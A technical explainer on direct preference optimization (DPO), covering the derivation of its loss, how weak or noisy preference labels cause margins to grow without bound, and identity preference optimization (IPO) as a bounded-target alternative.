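# Overfitting and reward scale in direct preference optimization on weak preference signals, and the calibrated and reward-augmented remedies

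## Preference pairs, DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO drops both steps. It needs a fixed set of comparisons, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a loss function that takes a few lines of code.

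Developers of open models widely adopted DPO. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the models trained with it. He also notes that reinforcement learning produced slightly better quality in several controlled comparisons, and that developers still use DPO because it is easy to run and iterate on.

The label in a comparison records which response won, but not by how much. Training therefore treats a response that nearly every judge would pick the same as one that barely wins. This can lead to overfitting, where the trained model separates two nearly equal responses as sharply as it separates a good one from a bad one. The missing margin also leaves it unclear what the size of DPO's implicit reward means. Both problems come from how the loss is derived.

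### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Human annotators read the two responses side by side and pick one, often also rating how strongly they prefer it. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for response A, through a tie, to a strong preference for response B, and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that has no midpoint and so rules out ties. The Anthropic researchers, like others, reduced the ratings to a binary label before training. "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one, so both may be correct or both wrong.

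Most popular datasets for DPO now rely on an AI judge. For the early UltraFeedback dataset, a language model scored several responses to each prompt, and the builders paired the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. Standard DPO doesn't use the size of the gap between the two scores. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle. Some newer data involves no comparison of responses, because the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

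Price explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. An AI judge gives more consistent answers, but its errors are systematic, such as favoring longer responses.

### The Bradley–Terry model

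To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes. Let the preference probability $p^*$ be the share of judges who would prefer the first response to the second. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

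The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5; a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, a difference of 2 about 0.88, and a difference of 3 about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Real preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences with a consistent order can also violate the model. If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry requires about 88% to prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so a larger neural network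 does not help.

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For a single pair, this means minimising $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO keeps this loss but defines the rewards differently.

### From the objective to the loss

The second stage of RLHF pursues two aims at once: high reward, and closeness to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training starts. For each prompt, the objective is

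$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses that the trained model generates. It is zero when the trained and reference models give the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is reliable and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

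This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one again. A response whose reward exceeds another's by exactly β gains a factor of $e$, about 2.7, relative to it. To check that this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the solution, solve for $r$, and substitute the result into the objective. The objective then becomes

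$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The $Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

As a recipe the solution is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round instead. Solving for the reward gives

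$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The preference probability then depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute.

What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it by maximum likelihood. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, and define the log-ratio margin

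$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h).$$

Each of the two terms in $h$ is a log-ratio. A response's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by β, and the implicit margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, $\beta h$. The language model therefore also serves as its own reward model. Software commonly logs these implicit rewards during training.

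An implicit reward equals the underlying reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by such a constant produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model, and that exactly one function in each set of these equivalent functions can be written as β times a log-ratio. Because the constant can differ between prompts, a response with an implicit reward of 0.4 on one prompt is not necessarily better in absolute terms than a response with 0.1 on another.

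### What the gradient does

Training changes the model in proportion to the slope of the loss. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dh} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

The minus sign means that a larger margin always lowers the loss. The factor β is a fixed multiplier on every update. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ equals $1-\sigma(\beta h)$, the probability of the opposite label under the current implicit rewards. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and it approaches 0 but never reaches it as the margin grows in favor of the correct ranking.

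At the start of training, the model and the reference are the same, so $h=0$ for every pair. Each pair then has a weight of one half, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows, and the slope is $-\beta/2$. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that the size of the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twenty-fold range of β.

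For the model's parameters θ, the chain rule turns the slope into

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Each training step pushes up the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, weighted by how wrong the current ranking is. Rafailov and colleagues report that this weight is essential because a naive version without it can make the language model degenerate. But neither the probability ratio nor the weight depends on how strongly judges preferred the chosen response. At $h=0$, the loss has the same slope for a near tie and a clear win, and the slopes stay equal as long as the margins do.

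### The best margin for a pair that many judges label

Suppose now that many judges label the same pair, and that a share $p$ of them prefers the first response. Let $h$ be the margin of the first response over the second. A share $p$ of the labels contributes the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, and the remaining $1-p$, with the responses swapped, contributes $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. The average loss and its slope are

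$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(h) = -p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \frac{d\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{dh} = \beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta h) - p\big].$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(\beta h)=p$. It is negative for smaller margins and positive for larger ones, so there is a single minimum, at

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Once the model's predicted probability exceeds the majority's true share of the labels, the dissenting labels reduce the margin more than the majority labels increase it. Wills and colleagues state the same result for a whole population of comparisons, where the log-odds of preference minimise the loss. With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the best margins are as follows:

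| Share preferring the first response, $p$ | Best implicit margin, $\beta h$ | Best log-ratio margin, $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

For a near tie, then, a small margin minimises the DPO loss. This result assumes that the model can set each pair's margin freely, but when preferences violate Bradley–Terry, the margins of pairs that share responses cannot all reach their best values at once. It also assumes many labels per pair, while a typical dataset has one. A single label amounts to $p=1$. For pairs that share no responses, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that no finite margin then minimises the loss, whatever the value of β.

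### One pair, worked through

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the preceding text, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Whole responses therefore have log-probabilities far below zero. In an invented example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40.

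| | Start | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −42 | −41 | −47 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −40 | −44 | −56 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| Log-ratio margin, $h$ | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Predicted preference, $\sigma(\beta h)$ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
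| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.287 |
| Slope, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | −0.050 | −0.038 | −0.025 |

At the start, the reference model prefers the rejected response, but this doesn't affect the loss because $h$ measures only change from the reference. By step A, the chosen response has gained a little and the rejected one has lost more. The margin of 5 gives a predicted preference of 0.62, and the slope has fallen by about a quarter.

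At step B the predicted preference is 0.75. If three in four judges prefer the chosen response, training should stop here, and with labels from many judges the average slope would be almost zero. With only one label, the slope is still −0.025, half its starting value, so training keeps widening the margin.

In step B, the chosen response also became less likely. Its log-ratio of −5 means that the trained model gives it about 1/148 of the probability that the reference model did. The loss still improved because the rejected response's log-ratio fell further.

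### The loss fixes only a difference

Nothing in the DPO loss prevents the probability of the chosen response from falling. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) shows that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but it does not compute that penalty, and it has no separate term to keep the chosen response likely. The two responses answer the same prompt and often share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less likely can easily do the same to the other.

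In practice, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses can fall together. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, over a thousand passes through 100 pairs of Anthropic's dialogue data. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 after the first pass to −308.3 after the last, while that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap therefore widened from 11.7 to 128.6, which lowers the loss. So many passes over so few pairs make this an extreme case, but *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows joint declines in Pythia-410M, another small model, on the same kind of data, and Lambert treats the pattern as one of DPO's core issues.

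The fall also tends not to correct itself. In the main experiment of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. Since a model's probabilities must sum to one, the probability that both responses lose goes to other texts, which no judge compared. Lambert says that the exact impact of this in practice is not well known.

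## What makes a preference signal weak

DPO treats a pair's single label as certain, though it often isn't. The two responses may be so close that any judge could prefer either one. Judges may hold firm views but disagree with each other. Or an annotator may have clicked the wrong button on an easy pair. These cases call for different training, but they look identical once the only record is which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

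### Near ties, splits and mistakes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of judges prefer the better response when the reward gap is 1, but only 55% do when it is 0.2. If a developer collects one label for each of many pairs with a gap of 0.2, about 45% of the labels will contradict the majority, even though no annotator has made an error.

A split among judges can produce the same 55%. Suppose about 55% of judges see a gap of 3 in favor of the first response, and the rest see the same gap in favor of the second. The table compares this pair with a near tie and with a clear win that has one label recorded backwards.

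| | Near tie | Split | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.2 for every judge | 3, in opposite directions for two groups | 3 for every judge |
| Share preferring the first response | 55% | 55% | 95% |
| Two different judges agree | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| The same judge, asked twice, agrees | 50% | 91% | 91% |

A second judge will probably disagree with the reversed label. Adding more judges cannot distinguish the near tie, where each judge has only a slight preference, from the split, where judges firmly disagree, because the vote is 55% in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask the same judges again or ask how strongly they feel.

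With many labels, the implicit margin that minimises the DPO loss is 0.2 for both the near tie and the split. That margin matches every judge's view in the near tie but no judge's view in the split. Whether the model should respond to a split by aiming for the middle, siding with the majority or asking the user a clarifying question is a decision about how it ought to behave. A single reversed label pushes the margin in the wrong direction.

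*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) formalises the difference between errors and near ties. In its "mislabeled" noise model, every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. In its "uncertain" noise model, the probability of a contrary label is $1-\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and α sets how sharply judges respond to it. With α = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability falls from 45% at a gap of 0.2 to 5% at a gap of 3. Both noise models assume one true reward for everyone, so neither can represent a split in people's preferences.

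The two kinds of noise also interact. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the first response and errors reverse a share ε of all labels, the share of labels in its favor becomes

$$p + \varepsilon(1-2p).$$

With ε = 0.2, the observed win rate for a clear win drops from 95% to 77%, which is what error-free annotators would produce for a reward gap of 1.2. The rate for a near tie drops from 55% to 53%. Random errors therefore make clear wins look moderate but barely change near ties.

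One experiment suggests that the amount of noise may matter more than its source. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained a 770-million-parameter model on labels corrupted in three ways: reversals at a constant rate, reversals that depend on the reward gap, and random errors in the rewards. The three kinds of noise did similar harm when the overall rate of labels contradicting the reward model was the same. But because a single reward model defined the truth, the experiment could not include cases where people's preferences are split. The test also counted only how often the trained model's responses scored higher than the starting model's, so it could not show whether the model had learned margins of the right size.

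### Measuring weakness

Nobody observes a pair's preference probability directly, so developers use proxies. The easiest to obtain is the gap between the scores that an AI judge gave the two responses. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, assume that GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10 reasonably approximate human preferences when human labels are missing. Such ratings are coarse, so equal scores can hide a real preference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that a judge that grades one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

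A large gap can be spurious too, because AI judges have biases. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The researchers also asked judges to compare two similar answers from the same model, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. These judges are now old, but when two answers are nearly tied, the label may depend on which came first.

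Annotators can also report their confidence. For a dataset of Reddit summaries, *DPL* set its thresholds at the 33rd and 66th percentiles of expert confidence, and *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested a training method on low-confidence pairs. Percentile thresholds put a fixed share of pairs in the lowest group, however clear the data are. *DPL* also used edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other. Edit distance can miss large differences in meaning, because a one-word change can make a correct answer false.

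The larger problem with confidence is that it reflects only one annotator's judgment. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed and each side rated its own choice as significantly better, so any one of those labels would look like a strong signal on its own.

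Agreement between annotators addresses this, but with only a few labels per pair, it depends heavily on chance. Under Bradley–Terry, with no ties allowed, four judges would be unanimous on 13% of pairs with a gap of 0.2 and on only 29% of pairs with a gap of 1. A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs would thus keep some near ties and discard most of the moderately clear pairs.

The last common proxy is a reward model's margin, which can be almost as large for a contested pair as for a clear win. Zhang and colleagues checked whether reward models give smaller margins where annotators see little difference. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong model at the time, the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring response was 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A model they trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated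 scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong opposing preferences.

### How common weak pairs are

The most direct count of weak pairs in a popular DPO dataset comes from UltraFeedback, where about 17% of pairs have equal scores. Both papers by Nath's group give this figure, so it counts as one finding. The share can differ between versions of the dataset because it depends on how developers build the pairs. For example, always pairing the best response with a strictly lower-scoring one leaves no ties on the score used. The count also excludes pairs whose scores differ by a point for no good reason.

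Human data contain more disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures overrepresent splits because they leave out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) sorted MultiPref differently and counted 4,413 unanimous pairs (42% of the total), 4,774 divergent pairs and 1,274 on which most annotators chose a tie.

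Most of the disagreement had causes other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. A pair could have several causes. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24%, because some annotators missed them or considered them less serious than others did. The share of labels that annotators would themselves call mistakes is probably smaller than that.

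### What the 20–40% figure counted

Papers on DPO often state that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. A typical example is *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which cites this range as the level of noise in preference data and gives "incorrect or ambiguous preferences" as examples. It then models the noise as random label reversals at one constant rate, which leaves out the ambiguity.

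One of their sources is Gao and colleagues, who compiled the range from earlier papers. Gao and colleagues define a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference. Their only figure for human annotators, whom they describe as crowd workers, is 19–37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They credit this figure to Zheng and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues had 58 experts annotate MT-Bench and calculated how often two randomly chosen judges agreed. Agreement was 81% without ties and 63% with ties included, so the 19–37% figure measures disagreement between people, not errors against an answer key. The other entries in the compilation concern AI judges and reward models. The reward model figures run from 21% to 37% and reflect how often a model fails to reproduce human labels that are themselves inconsistent.

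A disagreement rate is a poor estimate of an error rate. If every pair had a right answer and two judges erred independently, a 19% disagreement rate would imply that each judge was wrong about 11% of the time. The same rate could also arise without any errors if every pair had a reward gap of about 2.1.

Gao and colleagues' simulation supports the same conclusion. Their gap-dependent noise divides the reward gap by a temperature, and a temperature of 1 gives plain Bradley–Terry labels. Judging by the temperatures they needed for each noise rate, a temperature of 1 would make 20–25% of labels contradict the reward model on Reddit summaries and 25–30% on Anthropic's dialogues. If the reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, near ties and moderate preferences alone can account for much of the 20–40%.

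Newer figures can be misread in the same way. Cho and colleagues report that a separate reward model disagrees with 22.9% of labels in a sample of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Those labels come from an AI judge, so the figure measures disagreement between two models, either of which could be wrong.

### A small reward gap and a small implicit margin

The reward gap is a property of the data. It comes from a judge or reward model outside the training run and stays the same throughout training. The implicit margin depends on the model being trained, so it starts at zero for every pair, whatever the reward gap, and changes with each update. A small implicit margin may mean either that the pair is a near tie or that the model has not learned the pair yet. If the model overfits, even a near tie can end up with a large implicit margin.

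Similar terms make it easy to confuse the strength of a preference with a margin computed from the trained model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Curri-DPO, which sorts pairs by "reward differences" before training, and α-DPO, which derives its "reward margins" from the difference between the trained and reference models. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MixDPO* that binary labels do not reveal preference strength, but their "preference margin" is a difference in the trained model's log-probabilities.

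Some methods also use the implicit margin to decide which labels to trust. When the implicit rewards strongly contradict a label, standard DPO gives the pair more weight, assuming the model is wrong, while ROPO gives it less, assuming the label is wrong. The margin alone is not enough to tell which assumption is correct, because a hard but correctly labelled pair looks the same as an easy pair with a reversed label.

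Liang and colleagues' analysis of the DPO loss shows that a model's loss on a close pair is weak evidence of whether the pair is labelled correctly. Suppose that errors reverse 30% of labels and that 60% of judges prefer the better response in each pair. The loss is then guaranteed to be lower on a correctly labelled pair than on a reversed one only if the model's predicted preferences are already within 4 percentage points of their best values. Liang and colleagues consider this hard to achieve partway through training. Their replacement loss is meant to separate correct labels from reversed ones better, but it still relies on the implicit margin.

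Cho and colleagues test this kind of inference more thoroughly. Their method, PLC-DPO, compares each pair's implicit margin with a running average and gives the pair three weights, one each for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. It detects reversals fairly well. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, the average weight for "reversed" was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

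Ties are much harder to detect this way. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to classify individual pairs. In another test, the researchers added pairs with equal scores, and the weight for "reversed" separated them from ordinary pairs slightly better than the tie weight did. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights guide training and do not verify the labels. They also count a pair as a tie when the current implicit margin gives too little evidence, which includes pairs the model has yet to learn.

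In their theory, Zhu and colleagues compare the true probability of a contrary label with the model's uncertainty about the pair. In practice the true probability is unknown, so their algorithm uses the trained model's token probabilities to estimate which parts of a response to trust.

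## Why DPO overfits weak pairs

Suppose 60% of judges prefer the first of two responses. The best implicit margin for this pair is 0.405, which is a log-ratio margin of about 4 with β = 0.1. But if the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes DPO prone to overfitting and proposed a different loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* extends the argument by working out where the model's probability can end up.

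### From one label to an unbounded margin

With a single label, the observed share of judges who prefer the first response can only be 0 or 1. For the pair above, the label favors the first response 60% of the time, which makes a slight preference look unanimous. The other 40% of the time, the label also gets the direction wrong. A few more labels help only partly, since three judges would still be unanimous on 28% of such pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about a pair with a true preference probability of 0.8.

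A pair with only one label looks unanimous, so its best margin is infinite. The table shows what happens to the 60% pair when β = 0.1 and its one label favors the first response. The last column averages the loss over all judges, including the 40% who disagree with the label.

| Log-ratio margin, $h$ | Predicted preference | Loss on the one label | Average loss over all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
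| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4.1 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 8.2 | 0.69 | 0.365 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 46 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.850 |

The loss on the label falls in every row, but the average loss is lowest at the correct margin and returns to its starting value at about twice that margin. Beyond that point, the trained model predicts a new judge's choice with a higher average loss than a coin toss would.

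Raising β doesn't limit how large the margin can grow. The exact solution to the RLHF objective divides rewards by β, but a unanimous label implies an infinite reward gap, which stays infinite after the division, so the rejected response ends up with zero probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* concludes that β can slow the approach to this endpoint but cannot change it. For example, at a margin of 46, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the slope of the loss from about −0.001 to about −5 × 10⁻¹¹.

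Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. On that scale, raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 counts as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. RLHF uses the same scale, but they observe that its separate reward model tends to underfit in practice, partly because developers regularize it. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

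They tested the argument on toy problems with three possible responses and no prompt. In one dataset, response A beat B and C, and B beat C, with one label per pair. DPO converged to always giving A, whatever the value of β. In another test, a response that never won a comparison lost all its probability. Such responses are common in real data, where most responses appear only once.

This kind of overfitting can be hard to see in accuracy figures. Wills and colleagues measure how often the sign of a model's margin matches a judge's preference. On pairs with a 60–40 split, no model can exceed 60%. A model that memorizes one label per pair would score only 52%, because it learns the minority's view on 40% of the pairs. But the score depends only on the sign, so a margin of 46 in the right direction counts the same as a margin of 4.

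### What slows the drift

The proof that the best margin is infinite assumes the model can set the probability of each response separately. Real models share parameters across responses, which can keep the best margin finite. For example, a dataset might contain many near ties between a longer and a shorter response, with the longer one winning 60% of the time. If the model could adjust only its general preference for length, these pairs would act like many labels for one comparison, and the best margin would stay finite. To push every margin towards infinity, the model would have to memorize details that distinguish the pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* considers such memorization realistic because language models can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs.

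Memorization also requires repetition. During the first pass through the data, each label is new to the model, so apart from the effect of each pair's own update, training follows the average loss over all judges, which has a finite minimum. Overfitting in the strict sense starts when the model trains on the same labels again, so stopping after one pass removes much of the risk.

Even with repeated passes, the drift slows as it goes. If each step changes the margin in proportion to the slope of the loss, the time needed to reach a margin $h$ is proportional to

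$$\beta h + e^{\beta h} - 1.$$

By this formula, reaching the margin of 8.2 in the table takes 2.3 times as long as reaching the correct margin. A margin of 20 takes about 9 times as long, and a margin of 46 about 114 times. A low learning rate lengthens all of these times by the same factor. Real optimizers don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why short runs can stop well before the extreme outcomes in the proofs.

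The measurements are consistent with this explanation, though they are indirect. In the thousand-pass GPT-2 Medium run described earlier, the average margin grew by about 117 after the first pass. In more ordinary training, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's responses beat the starting model's in 64.2% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The best of the paper's own methods, which train on scores from a separate reward model, reached 65.8%. If overfitting had ruined the DPO model, the difference should have been much larger. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a win rate doesn't measure whether the margins on near ties are the right size.

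Low preference accuracy is not evidence against overfitting either. Wills and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that DPO often improves preference accuracy only modestly, and suggest the reference model may be part of the reason. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen response's, the trained model will give the chosen response the higher probability only once the margin exceeds 10. For a 60–40 pair, a correctly trained model would stop at a margin of 4 and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

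Stopping early limits the drift but doesn't give each pair the right margin. Near ties and clear wins start with the same slope, so a short run pushes both margins up equally. If training stopped with every margin at 11, that would be 2.7 times the correct value for a pair with 60% agreement, but little more than a third of it for a pair with 95% agreement.

### IPO replaces the logarithm with a fixed target

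Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). Where RLHF in effect maximizes the log-odds that a response beats an alternative, IPO maximizes the probability itself, with the same KL penalty. Let $g(y)$ be the average probability that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the distribution that produced the data. The best margin between two responses is then

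$$h^*(y,y') = \frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\beta}.$$

Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the margin cannot exceed 1/β, so β again controls how far the model moves. For example, if two responses have equal reference probabilities and every judge prefers the same one, IPO gives the preferred response 99.3% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

To train on labelled pairs, IPO uses a squared loss:

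$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again once the margin passes its target. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the first response, the average loss is

$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Its slope is $2h - (2p-1)/\beta$, which is zero at

$$h = \frac{p-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, the two methods have the following targets:

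| Share preferring the first response, $p$ | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 5.0 |

For the 60% pair, IPO's correct margin is 1, but a single label sets the target at 5 or −5. IPO therefore limits the error but doesn't remove it. The error is also largest on weak pairs. When 95% of judges agree, the correct target is 4.5 and a label from the majority sets it at 5, but for a near tie the target is several times too large. Errors can cancel if the model learns from many similar pairs, because 60% of the labels at 5 and 40% at −5 average 1, but they don't cancel if the model memorizes each pair. Reward distillation, Cal-DPO and label smoothing, which later sections cover, also give the margin a finite target.

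Fixed targets can conflict. With β = 0.1, each label sets a target gap of 5, so "A beats B" and "B beats C" put A and C 10 apart. Adding the label "A beats C" should strengthen the case that A is better than C, but its target is also 5, so the best compromise reduces the gap to 6.7. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves this effect for chains of any length above two.

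Like DPO, IPO also doesn't constrain the probability of each response on its own. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far either one moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that they guarantee a unique solution only when the data cover every response the reference model can produce. If the data leave out one of three possible responses, infinitely many models minimize the loss, each giving the missing response a different probability.

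IPO was originally tested only on toy problems. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* later compared it with other methods on Reddit summaries, using preference data in which length was a misleading cue. When the training labels did not favor longer summaries, the methods that trained on reward model scores significantly outperformed DPO and also IPO, whose bounded margin doesn't help when a label favors the wrong summary.

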